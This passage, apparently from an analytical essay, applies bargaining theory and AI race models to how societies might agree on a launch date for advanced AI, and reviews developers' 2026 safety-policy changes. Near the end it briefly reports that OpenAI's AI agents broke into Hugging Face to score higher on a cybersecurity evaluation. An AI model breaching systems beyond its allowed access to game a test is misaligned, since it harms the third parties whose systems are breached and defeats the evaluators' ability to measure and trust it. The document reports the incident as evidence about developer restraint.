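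The wasteful race also hurts longtermists, which makes the agreed date earlier. If the shortcuts had lowered only the person-affecting fallback, to 980 life-years, and left the longtermist one at 0.80, the Nash date would have risen from 0.9 to 5.9 years. The longtermists' own loss, from 0.80 to 0.70, lowers it to 4.1. The theorem in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* gives the direction of each step, but which step is larger depends on the numbers. If the skipped safety work threatened humanity's survival but spared most people now alive, the agreed date could be earlier than in the table.

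### Why a permanent halt gives an earlier date than a long pause

A permanent halt is the slowest fallback, but its Nash date is 5.8 years, compared with 25 for the fifty-year pause. Longtermists do almost as well under the pause as under any agreement, since it gives humanity a 95.0% chance of a long future and no agreement could offer more than 96.2%. Living people lose well over half of the life expectancy they could have had. Longtermists can therefore hold out for a late date. The agreement raises the chance of a long future by only about one percentage point, while it raises living people's life expectancy from 429 to about 761 years.

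A permanent halt removes that advantage. If it lowered only the person-affecting fallback, from 429 to 40 life-years, the Nash date would move slightly later, from 25 to 27 years. But the longtermist fallback also drops, from 0.95 to zero, so longtermists now badly need an agreement too. With both fallbacks this low, the Nash solution compares proportional changes. Delaying the launch from 5.8 to 29 years would raise humanity's chances by a relative 8.5% but shrink living people's gain over the halt by 38%, so the product rule keeps the launch early.

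The Nash date is much more sensitive to the value longtermists place on the fifty-year pause, which they already find nearly ideal, than to the value they place on the permanent halt. If the pause gave humanity a 90% chance of a long future instead of 95%, perhaps because the world became more dangerous in the meantime, the Nash date would fall from 25 to 18 years. A longtermist might also reject the value of zero for a permanent halt, arguing that humanity could find other ways to make itself safe. Raising that value to 0.5 would move the Nash date only from 5.8 to 9.4 years.

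### An efficient fallback wins outright

Suppose the fallback were a launch in year 10 after ten years of full safety work. Every earlier date is worse for longtermists and every later date is worse for living people, so one side would refuse any change. The launch would therefore come in year 10, the only outcome that leaves neither side worse off than the fallback. The two formulas don't help here, because no agreement gives a Nash product above zero and the Kalai–Smorodinsky fractions have denominators of zero.

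The same reasoning applies to any fallback date between 0.7 and 29 years, provided that the safety work is done in full. Credences only affect how the surplus is divided, and there is no surplus here, so they make no difference. If the fallback were a launch in year 20, an agent with 99% credence in the person-affecting view would still have to wait twenty years. Whoever gets an efficient date accepted as the fallback has in effect chosen the launch date, whichever of the two solutions is used.

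If the fallback is a fifty-year pause, both sides would prefer a shorter one, because even for longtermists the background risk of extinction outweighs any further gain in safety after year 29. If the fallback were a twenty-year pause followed by a launch, it would already be efficient, so the agreed date would be exactly 20 years. Extending the fallback from twenty years to fifty moves the Nash date by only five years.

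When the fallback is the current trajectory, the gains from agreement come from extra safety work. Every agreement in the example includes the full safety programme, which cuts risk by 10% a year, whereas on the current trajectory risk falls from 20% to 18% in three years, or about 3.5% a year. The parties could keep the launch in year 3, do the extra safety work, and both be better off. Better precautions in the fallback would make the agreed date earlier. If developers did all of this work without an agreement, the risk in year 3 would be 14.6%, the fallback would be efficient, and the Nash date would move from 4.1 years to 3.

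The opposite assumption also leaves no room for agreement. Suppose the parties could bargain only over the date, and safety work continued at the slower 3.5% whatever they decided. Living people would then prefer to launch at once, and longtermists would prefer to wait more than fifty years. A launch in year 3 would lie on this new frontier, so again no alternative would be better for both sides. Bargaining over the pace of development but not over safety effort may therefore produce no deal that benefits both sides.

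### No date is acceptable under every fallback

Since neither side accepts less than its fallback, many dates drop out before either solution comes into play. With the current trajectory as the fallback, living people would refuse any launch after 7.1 years, and longtermists would refuse any launch before 0.9. With the fifty-year pause as the fallback, longtermists would refuse anything before year 17. (Living people would accept any date up to 50, but a date after 29 is worse for both sides than 29 itself.)

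The two ranges don't overlap, so no date is acceptable under both fallbacks. A lottery over dates doesn't help either, because it would have to give living people at least 1,068 life-years and humanity at least a 95% chance, and no point in the feasible set does both.

A compromise launch date of ten years fails under both fallbacks. It is too late for living people if the alternative is the current trajectory and too early for longtermists if the alternative is the pause. An uncertain agent who can't decide between these two fallbacks has no neutral date to choose. Two real parties may have the same problem if they expect different things to happen after a failed negotiation. If living people's representatives expect the current trajectory to continue and the longtermists expect a pause, each side will reject every date that the other could accept, even though they agree about every risk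 in the model.

Real parties may also be unable to keep to an agreed date. Gan reports an AI Futures Project estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country halted its frontier work. A government acting alone might then delay the launch by only about a year beyond the current trajectory, to roughly year 4 in the example. The agreed date of 4.1 years is close to that limit. A launch in year 25 is far beyond it and would require rival countries to join the agreement, so bargaining over such a date within one country may be pointless without them.

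### How much the choice of solution matters

Under any given fallback, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky launch dates never differ by much more than two years. The gaps are largest under the permanent halt and the fifty-year pause. But changing the fallback from the current trajectory to the fifty-year pause moves the agreed date by about 21 years under Nash and 18 under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

*A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) rescales every two-sided problem so that the fallback is worth 0 to each side and each side's largest possible gain is 1. On that scale, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky agreements are never more than √5/6, or about 0.37, apart. They are furthest apart when one side can get its largest possible gain while the other still gets half of its own. Nash then gives the first side 1 and the other 1/2, while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each side 2/3.

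In the mild race, living people's favourite date already gives longtermists about half of the largest gain they could have had. The two solutions are about 0.16 apart on Steinerberger's scale, the largest distance in the example, but their launch dates differ by only six weeks. This is because living people have so little to gain or lose that a large fraction of it is worth only a short delay. Under the permanent halt, the dates are two years apart, but the distance on the scale is only about 0.03. The scale measures how differently the solutions treat the sides' possible gains, so someone who cares about the launch date would have to convert the result back into years.

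The even lottery and the worst-of-each point give 10.6 years under both solutions, even though the lottery is much better for both sides, by 214 life-years and 7.5 percentage points. The dates match because the lottery lies exactly halfway along the straight line from the worst-of-each point to the ideal point, where both sides would get their favourite dates, and the frontier happens to be almost symmetrical about that line. Moving the fallback along the line therefore improves both sides' positions in balance. Measured from the worst-of-each point, a launch at 10.6 years gives each side about 75% of its largest possible gain. With a differently shaped frontier, the two solutions could give different dates, and so could the two fallbacks.

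### Different credences and a higher initial risk

So far the two views have had equal weight, which gives a Nash date of 4.1 years when the fallback is the current trajectory. With the same fallback, an uncertain agent with 75% credence in the person-affecting view would have a weighted Nash date of 2.9 years. With 75% credence in longtermism, the date would be 5.4 years, so reversing the agent's odds from 3:1 to 1:3 changes it by two and a half years. More extreme credences can't push the date outside the range from 0.9 to 7.1 years, because beyond either limit one of the views would do better under the fallback.

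With the fifty-year pause as the fallback, the same two sets of credences give 21.7 and 27.1 years. An agent who mostly believes the person-affecting view but uses the pause would launch about sixteen years later than an agent who mostly believes longtermism but uses the current trajectory. In this example at least, it would be a mistake to study one's moral credences carefully and then pick a fallback for convenience.

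The initial risk matters too, and 20% may be too low. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, which Gan uses, the chance of an irreversible loss of human control is 75% over a full-speed run from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Raising the initial risk to 50%, with everything else unchanged, moves the two sides' best dates to 9.4 and 37.7 years.

Raising the risk at launch from 20% to 50% has the largest effect when the fallback is the mild race. At 20%, launching immediately reduces living people's life expectancy by less than one year compared with their ideal date. At 50%, it gives them 700 expected life-years out of a possible 910, and humanity has only an even chance of survival. They would now prefer any launch date up to 27.8 years away to the race. With equal weights again, the Nash date rises from 0.9 to 12.6 years, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky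 date from 1.0 to 14.7. A race is a strong fallback for the person-affecting side only if the risk at launch is low enough that living people would want to launch almost immediately.

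## What failing to agree can mean

The worked example gave each fallback as a single pair of utilities, but talks can fail in more than one way. In a wage dispute, a union and an employer may stay deadlocked through a long strike, and their incomes during the strike are their impasse payoffs. A fire might close the factory for good, and whatever each side would then have left is its breakdown payoff. A worker with a job offer elsewhere has an outside option, because she can leave whenever she likes. A union that vows in advance to wreck the machinery if talks fail is trying to create a threat point, a fallback that exists only because someone committed to it. (Some economists use "threat point" for any fallback, including those that nobody has threatened.)

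These payoffs affect an agreement in different ways. To see how, we need a model of the negotiation itself, which the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions leave out.

### Bargaining by alternating offers

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, supplied the standard model of bargaining by alternating offers. Two sides must divide a pie of size 1. Side 1 proposes a division, and side 2 either accepts it or makes a counteroffer in the next round. They keep taking turns with no time limit. Each round of delay multiplies the value of side 1's eventual share by δ₁ and side 2's by δ₂, both slightly below 1, and both sides get nothing if they never agree. A threat has no effect in the model unless the side making it would want to carry it out when the time came.

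Side 2 accepts any offer at least as good as what it could get by refusing and proposing in the next round, so side 1 offers exactly that much. Let x be side 1's share when it makes the proposal, and y its share when side 2 does. Then

y = δ₁x and 1 − x = δ₂(1 − y)

which gives

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both discount factors are 0.9, side 1 asks for 52.6% and side 2 accepts at once. If both are 0.99, side 1 gets 50.3%, so the advantage of going first disappears as the loss from delay between offers shrinks. Differences in patience matter much more than who goes first. If side 1's discount factor is 0.9 and side 2's is 0.99, side 1 gets only 9%. In a variant where each side loses a fixed amount per round instead of a percentage, the side that loses less per round gets all or nearly all of the pie.

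### Costly delay and the risk of collapse

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared two reasons why sides might settle. In one version of the negotiation, delay leaves the sides worse off. In the other, nobody minds waiting, but each refusal carries a small chance that talks will collapse. As the pressure to settle becomes negligible, both versions lead to the Nash solution, provided the right fallback is used for each.

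If the pressure to agree comes from delay, the right disagreement point is the impasse payoff, which is what the sides get while they negotiate without agreeing. In Rubinstein's model this payoff is zero for both, so two equally patient sides split the pie equally. If their patience differs, the agreement is a weighted Nash solution, with weights proportional to 1/ρ₁ and 1/ρ₂, where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the sides' yearly discount rates.

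If the pressure comes from the risk of collapse, the right fallback is the breakdown payoff. Suppose a refusal ends the talks with probability α, leaving the sides with b₁ and b₂. Side 1 will then accept a share y if

y = (1 − α)x + αb₁

and a similar equation holds for side 2. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides, shows that side 1's share approaches b₁ + ½(1 − b₁ − b₂) as α shrinks. This is the straight-line formula from the Nash solution, with the breakdown payoffs as the fallback. Endless talk is impossible here, since talks that never produce an agreement must eventually collapse, and patient sides do not care how long that takes.

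This supports the Nash solution more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In their survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) describe a game by Hervé Moulin that leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement. The game begins with an auction for the right to make the first proposal, and they question whether such a procedure counts as bargaining in the usual sense.

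### An outside option only sets a floor

A side's outside option, the best alternative it has elsewhere, has no effect unless it is worth more than the side would get by staying. According to the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues, models of wage bargaining commonly assume instead that a side with a good outside option gets the value of that option plus half of what remains. The table shows side 1's share of the pie when both sides are equally patient and lose little by waiting, and side 2 gets nothing if talks fail.

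| What side 1 gets if talks fail | Side 1's share if this is a breakdown payoff | Side 1's share if this is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If side 1 has an outside option of 0.4, side 2 has no reason to believe a threat to leave, because side 1 expects 0.5 if it stays. If the option rises to 0.6, the threat becomes credible, and side 2 must offer 0.6 but no more, since side 1 would then rather accept than leave. Unlike an outside option of 0.4, a breakdown payoff of 0.4 raises side 1's share, because talks could collapse whether side 1 wanted it or not, and receiving 0.4 in a collapse makes refusing an offer less risky for side 1.

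If both sides have outside options better than their shares under the Nash solution, they do not agree. The principle also depends on when a side can leave. It holds if a side must hear an offer before leaving, so that the other side always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. If a side can instead leave just after the other refuses its offer, the model has several possible outcomes, and in some of them a "final offer" works. The survey also reports that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached very different conclusions about outside options from a somewhat different model.

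### Impasse, breakdown and exit in AI development

These models come from the study of wages and prices, so applying them to the pace of AI development takes some judgement. The current trajectory is closest to an impasse, since governments can talk for years while developers continue under present policies. An unrestrained race resembles a breakdown if an event outside the parties' control, such as a spy scandal, permanently ends the talks and developers then abandon their precautions. A country or company that could slow down or speed up by itself has an outside option.

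In the worked example, suppose two governments with equal bargaining power represent the two views, and the current trajectory is the impasse. The Nash date is then 4.1 years, which gives living people 1,103 expected life-years and humanity an 86.7% chance of a long future. Now suppose the longtermist government could walk out and slow the leading developers for one year before rivals caught up. If they spent that year on full safety work, the launch would come in year 4 with a 16.2% risk, and humanity's chance of a long future would be 83.5%. Since this is lower than the chance under the agreement, the option should not move the date. Using it as the fallback would wrongly give a date of 4.6 years.

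The person-affecting government might have a stronger option, which is to leave and race, launching immediately at a 20% risk. Living people would then get 1,120 life-years, more than the agreement gives them. To match that, the longtermist government would have to bring the launch forward to 1.4 years, the latest date that gives living people as many. If the same race instead resulted from a breakdown that neither government could prevent, the Nash date would be 0.9 years.

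If skipped safety work raised the risk from an immediate launch to 30%, walking out would give living people only 980 life-years, so the option would have no effect on the agreement, however much longtermists feared it. The harm an outside option would do to the side left behind does not affect the agreement as long as that side would still rather agree, whereas both sides' payoffs from a breakdown do.

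### When a launch overtakes the talks

The comparison between the current trajectory and a wage strike is flawed because a strike can continue for as long as both sides can bear it, while the current trajectory ends in a launch, after which there is no launch date left to discuss. The longer the parties talk, the more likely it is that the launch will happen before they agree.

The 1989 survey covers talks in which delay is costly and collapse is also possible. Let λ be the yearly rate at which talks collapse, and set the impasse payoff at zero. Side i's fallback is then

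λbᵢ/(λ + ρᵢ)

If the impasse payoff is not zero, the fallback is an average of the impasse and breakdown payoffs, weighted by ρᵢ and λ respectively. Suppose a side discounts the future at 2.5% a year, the death rate in Bostrom's model. If a launch would end the talks after three years on average, λ is one third a year, and the breakdown payoff carries 93% of the weight. If λ is 1% a year, it carries 29%.

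Patience also matters less when talks could collapse soon. Each side's weight in the Nash product is proportional to 1/(λ + ρᵢ). If there were no risk of collapse, longtermists who discount delay only for the background extinction risk of 0.1% a year would have 25 times the weight of a side that discounts at 2.5%. With λ at one third, they would have only 7% more. A longtermist government that hoped to outwait its opponent would therefore gain little if developers might launch within a few years.

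A launch on a known date would raise a different problem, because the side that makes the last offer before it could gain an advantage. Osborne's slides show that when offers must stop after a fixed number of rounds, whoever makes the last one can claim the whole remaining surplus, since the other side's only alternative is failure. If the parties lose nothing by waiting, earlier offers don't change this result. If waiting does hurt them, the side that makes an earlier offer can keep part of the surplus. The parties to a pace agreement might therefore fight over the negotiating timetable as well as the launch date.

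Rubinstein's model also assumes that both sides lose from delay. This is doubtful if developers hold back a launch and continue their safety research while governments talk. In the worked example, humanity's chance of a long future would rise for 29 years under these conditions, so longtermists would have no reason to settle quickly.

The pace of development can also change during talks. Developers may speed up to build more before any limit applies, or slow down to show good faith. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the parties play a separate game between offers, which determines what each gets in every round without a deal. The negotiation can then have several equilibria. An analyst who assumes that the current trajectory will continue during talks is therefore making an assumption about how the parties will behave while they disagree.

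The bargainers' own behavior may also affect the chance of a breakdown. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, toughness affects both how the pie is divided and how likely a breakdown is, and the side with the larger share has less reason to be tough because it has more to lose. If a government's toughness over launch dates could set off a race, the race would be partly that government's doing. It would fall between a breakdown and an exit, so neither the simple rule for breakdowns nor the one for exits would fit it.

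### Nash's theory of threats

So far, no side has chosen its fallback to hurt the other. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) allows for this by adding a stage before the bargaining in which each side commits to what it will do if talks fail. Together, the two commitments set the threat point, and the sides then bargain from that point.

In the bargaining stage, each side makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand. If the demands are compatible, each side gets what it asked for. Otherwise, each gets its threat-point payoff. Many pairs of demands could be stable, so Nash supposed that the sides are slightly unsure which demands are compatible. As this uncertainty shrinks, the agreement approaches the Nash solution. Both sides can foresee this when they choose their threats, and Nash proved that every equilibrium of the whole game leads to the same agreement.

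On the straight frontier, where the sides' utilities sum to 1, side 1 gets (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2, so only the difference between the fallbacks matters. Suppose that without threats each side would have 0.3 if talks failed, and they would agree on 0.5 each. Side 1 now commits to an action that, if talks fail, would lower its own utility by 0.1 and side 2's by 0.3. The fallback becomes (0.2, 0) and the agreement (0.6, 0.4). Side 1 gains 0.1, and if they agree it doesn't have to carry out the threat. On this frontier, a threat benefits the side that makes it whenever it would hurt the other side more.

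*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), which is mainly about cooperation between agents too far apart to communicate, gives an example in which a threat leaves its victim worse off than if there had been no bargaining. If both players pursue their own interests, each gets 3. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing only its own action. By cooperating, they could get 4 each, and the Nash bargaining solution would choose this outcome if the equilibrium were the fallback. But player 2 can instead commit to an action that leaves player 1 with −3 and player 2 with 2.

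From that threat point, the Nash solution gives player 1 a payoff of 2.5 and player 2 a payoff of 4.75. (Treutlein states the result as gains over the threat point, 5.5 and 2.75.) Carrying out the threat would reduce player 2's payoff by one unit and player 1's by six. Making it raises player 2's payoff from 4 to 4.75 and leaves player 1 with less than the 3 available without any agreement. Player 1 accepts because the alternative is now −3.

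The same mechanism can operate in a bargain over pace. In the worked example, suppose states on the longtermist side commit to sabotaging other countries' data centres if talks fail. The sabotage would delay the launch on the current trajectory from year 3 to year 6, and hurried repairs would raise the risk from 18% to 19%. If the states carried out the threat, living people would lose 86 expected life-years and humanity's chance of a long future would fall by 1.2 percentage points, so the longtermist side would be worse off by its own standards. But making the threat moves the Nash date from 4.1 to 6.0 years, which benefits that side by raising humanity's chance under the agreement by 2.1 points.

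A frightening threat does not always work. If states on the person-affecting side responded by threatening a wasteful race instead of the current trajectory, the Nash date would remain 4.1 years, because the damage to their own side would cancel the advantage gained from the threat.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A commitment must hold even when the party that made it would rather abandon it. Once talks fail, carrying out the sabotage in the example would make both sides worse off, so the states that threatened it would have a reason to back down. Thomas Schelling, whose work on commitment the 1989 survey follows, stressed how hard it is for real parties to bind themselves in this way. Such threats are binding in Nash's model and absent from Rubinstein's, which explains much of the difference between their results.

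Some commitments over AI might hold, for instance if a law requires retaliation or a government puts officials who want to retaliate in charge. Such commitments can also backfire. The survey describes a model by Vincent Crawford in which the parties don't know in advance how much backing down from a demand will hurt them. They sometimes reach an impasse, and making commitments harder to abandon doesn't necessarily make an impasse less likely.

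Treutlein doubts that threat points suit bargains between humans, partly because people often can't commit credibly. He also thinks that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, and so should not measure the gains from an agreement from a point that the other side created by threatening them. Such a refusal still requires some other fallback. In a footnote, he observes that the difference between extortion and fair trade depends on what one takes to be the default outcome. (Whether it is fair to reward threats is a separate moral question.)

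### Three or more parties

The two-party results do not extend easily to a treaty among several states. In Avner Shaked's three-player version of the alternating-offers model, all three players must approve a division of the pie. If they are reasonably patient (a discount factor of at least one half), every possible division can be an equilibrium outcome, so the model gives no definite prediction even if everyone knows what failure would bring.

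The outcome in which everyone acts alone can also be an unstable fallback. In an example by Treutlein, three players acting alone get 5, 5 and 15, and an agreement among all three could give them 6, 6 and 17. But players 1 and 2 can make a separate deal that gives them 8 each and leaves player 3 with 5, so they have no reason to guarantee player 3 the 15 it would get if nobody cooperated. No feasible agreement gives players 1 and 2 at least 8 each and player 3 at least 15.

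Two leading AI powers might similarly agree on a pace that suits them and ignore a third country that did well while they competed. To avoid this, Treutlein suggests a fallback in which each player does as well as it can while the others form whatever coalitions are worst for it. These coalitions must be efficient for their own members, which rules out harming others for no benefit to the coalition. The Nash solution from this fallback leaves no group with a reason to break away, at least when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players.

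### Can moral views make threats?

Most of this analysis doesn't apply to a single agent who is uncertain between moral views. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt refer readers to the 1986 paper for the subtleties of the disagreement point, but that paper's reasoning relies on bargainers who grow impatient or fear that talks will collapse. A moral theory can't do either, and it can't leave the bargaining for a better offer, although the agent may come to give it less credence.

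Indecision is the nearest equivalent to an impasse. If a government's adviser can't decide between the two views, the government may do nothing, and AI development will continue on its current trajectory. Each view assigns some value to that outcome, so the adviser could use it as the fallback. But the alternating-offers model would not justify that choice, because it explains why bargainers accept or refuse offers, and the two views don't make offers to each other.

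Threats are even harder to make sense of. Only the agent can act, so a threat from one of her moral views would have to be her own plan to do something wrong according to her other view, and she could decide not to carry it out. Real threats become possible if she hands power to separate representatives. A philanthropist might give one fund to a manager who works to benefit people alive now and another to a manager who works to benefit the long-run future. These managers could threaten to undo each other's work, and any bargain between them would be between real parties.

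An agent could still imagine what each view would threaten if it were a person and use the result as her fallback. A view would then gain influence because of the outcomes it gives no weight to. Suppose an imagined longtermist threatens a measure that cuts living people's expectation on the current trajectory from 1,068 to 900 life-years without affecting humanity's chance of survival. The longtermist loses nothing by this threat, and it moves the Nash date from 4.1 to 7.8 years. An imagined advocate for living people could instead threaten to reduce humanity's chance of a long future from 82% to 70% through damage that takes effect only after everyone now alive has died. The advocate would also lose nothing, and the threat would move the date from 4.1 to 2.4 years. Neither threat gives the agent any reason to think the view behind it is more likely to be true.

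## Racing or the current trajectory as the fallback

The most literal way to choose a fallback is to predict what would happen if the talks failed. This has some appeal when the parties are real, since a government offered a launch date will compare it with what it expects to get otherwise. The prediction has to include the risk at launch as well as the date, because in the worked example the agreed date depended on how much each side would lose without a deal. The pessimistic prediction is a race, in which each developer hurries because it expects its rivals to hurry. A milder prediction is that development continues on its current trajectory.

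### Why developers would cut safety in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race as a game between n teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

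Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win, so the cut brings an expected benefit of εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the benefit and the cost are equal, so

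s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 2, so the largest possible difference in capability counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows them all |
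|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more rivals and more enmity generally raise the risk. Surprisingly, so does more information. When every team knows every capability, the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity. A leader with a close rival therefore drops nearly all its precautions. But if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and more competition makes a weak team less likely to win.

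This model is an incomplete source for a fallback because it does not include time, so it gives a risk but no date. It does explain how a race could be disastrous according to both moral views even though no team would gain by being more careful on its own. A firm might care very much which firm wins, but someone who wants to live longer, or who wants humanity to survive, has much less reason to care.

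### How fast the racers would go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds dates, using a model of three companies in a takeoff period that begins with automated coding and ends with AI that outperforms top experts. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. The company that wins the commercial contest gets a prize, and arriving early improves the odds of winning.

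A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard (the danger of catastrophe added up over the whole period) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's figures this comes to 8.3% a month. Under a common rule that set one pace for all the companies, the delay would be worth accepting for a reduction of only r, or 0.25%. The figures differ because a racing company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and because it can gain a lead that takes the prize from someone else, which no company can do under a common rule.

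In this model, three racing companies finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe, and a common rule would stretch it to 69 months and cut the probability to 6%. With two companies, the race takes about 28 months and the probability is 53%. With four or five, it takes under 15 months and the probability is 81%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project's scenario and then chose κ so that racing companies would go at that speed. The model therefore shows how strong the rivalry would have to be to produce such a race, and is not a forecast of one. If the probability at full speed were 25%, the common rule would lower it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

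Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, come closer to asking whether a race would happen at all. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a full stop to a maximum of 1, and each can see what the other has done. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, somewhere between 0 and 1. As long as the leading firm's capability stays at or below the level that safety research has reached, there is no danger. Above that level, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Let λ be the danger of an all-out race, expressed as a constant rate. Then:

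- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level at the edge of safety will not keep to a safe pace for good.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. A danger of 0.9 lies between them, so either outcome is possible. Both firms would prefer that both pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone, because against a rival that always races it would only lose its lead. In this middle range, what would happen without a deal depends on what the firms expect of each other, and even talks that ended without a treaty could change those expectations.

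The model also implies that greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain, but one experiment gives some reason to doubt this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate money, but each one added to the risk for the participant who made it, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The data supported neither the preregistered comparison between risk levels nor a role for participants' attitudes to risk. Unsafe choices seemed to come from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind. A missing effect in a laboratory game is weak evidence, and each participant's risk was private, whereas a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model hits both firms. Still, it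 would be unwise to assume that greater danger alone will make developers slow down.

The models differ on the effects of information about rivals' progress, though less than they seem to. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only lead it to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other. If a firm could hide its progress for a while, it could build up a lead before its rival noticed, which would make pacing harder to sustain. Outside evaluators working inside the companies might shorten that delay. In Gan's model, companies that published every research finding immediately would slow to the common-rule pace because none could get ahead, but they would be sharing the technology as well as reporting on it.

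None of the newer models explains much about cutting corners on safety. Gan fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety, and Fudenberg and Koh fix the speed of safety research. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two identical rivals meant to resemble the United States and China, also takes the rate of safety learning as given. Whether a race would be more like the mild or the wasteful race in the worked example therefore remains largely a matter of judgement, even though the agreed date differs by more than three years between the two cases.

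### What developers did in 2026

A change in the safety policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives some evidence about how much restraint to expect without a binding agreement. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that commitment.

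Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable highly capable model, but this delay lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their own safety and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The July 2026 version still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

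These commitments resemble the pacing equilibrium, in which the leader is far enough ahead to wait and each firm holds back because the other does. But they do not cover a close contest against a careless rival, which is the situation people have in mind when they worry about a race. They also depend on knowing what competitors are doing, and the company admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

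Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave reasons for the change besides fear of rivals: tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had acted slowly, and no company could meet some of the higher security standards alone. Press coverage put more weight on competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

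The claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe is open to dispute. In Gan's model, if one of three companies slows to the common-rule pace, the other two slow somewhat too, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. But the three companies are equally careful, so the model can't be used to test Anthropic's argument, which is about a careful company losing its influence to careless ones.

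OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, paused its model training for a time after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the pause. So a developer may stop without an agreement and without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI stopped after its own failure, when carrying on might have hurt the company. A company could pause after every such failure and still refuse to delay a launch because of risks that fall mostly on other people.

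Many people inside the industry asked for help with coordination. In June, Anthropic called for a mechanism through which leading developers and governments could slow or temporarily pause together (Quartz, 2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to the statement, every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

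In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced their support, while critics suspected that government intervention would mainly protect the incumbents. A chief executive risks little by publicly supporting a slowdown, but these statements do suggest that the people who run these companies don't expect the pace to slow by itself.

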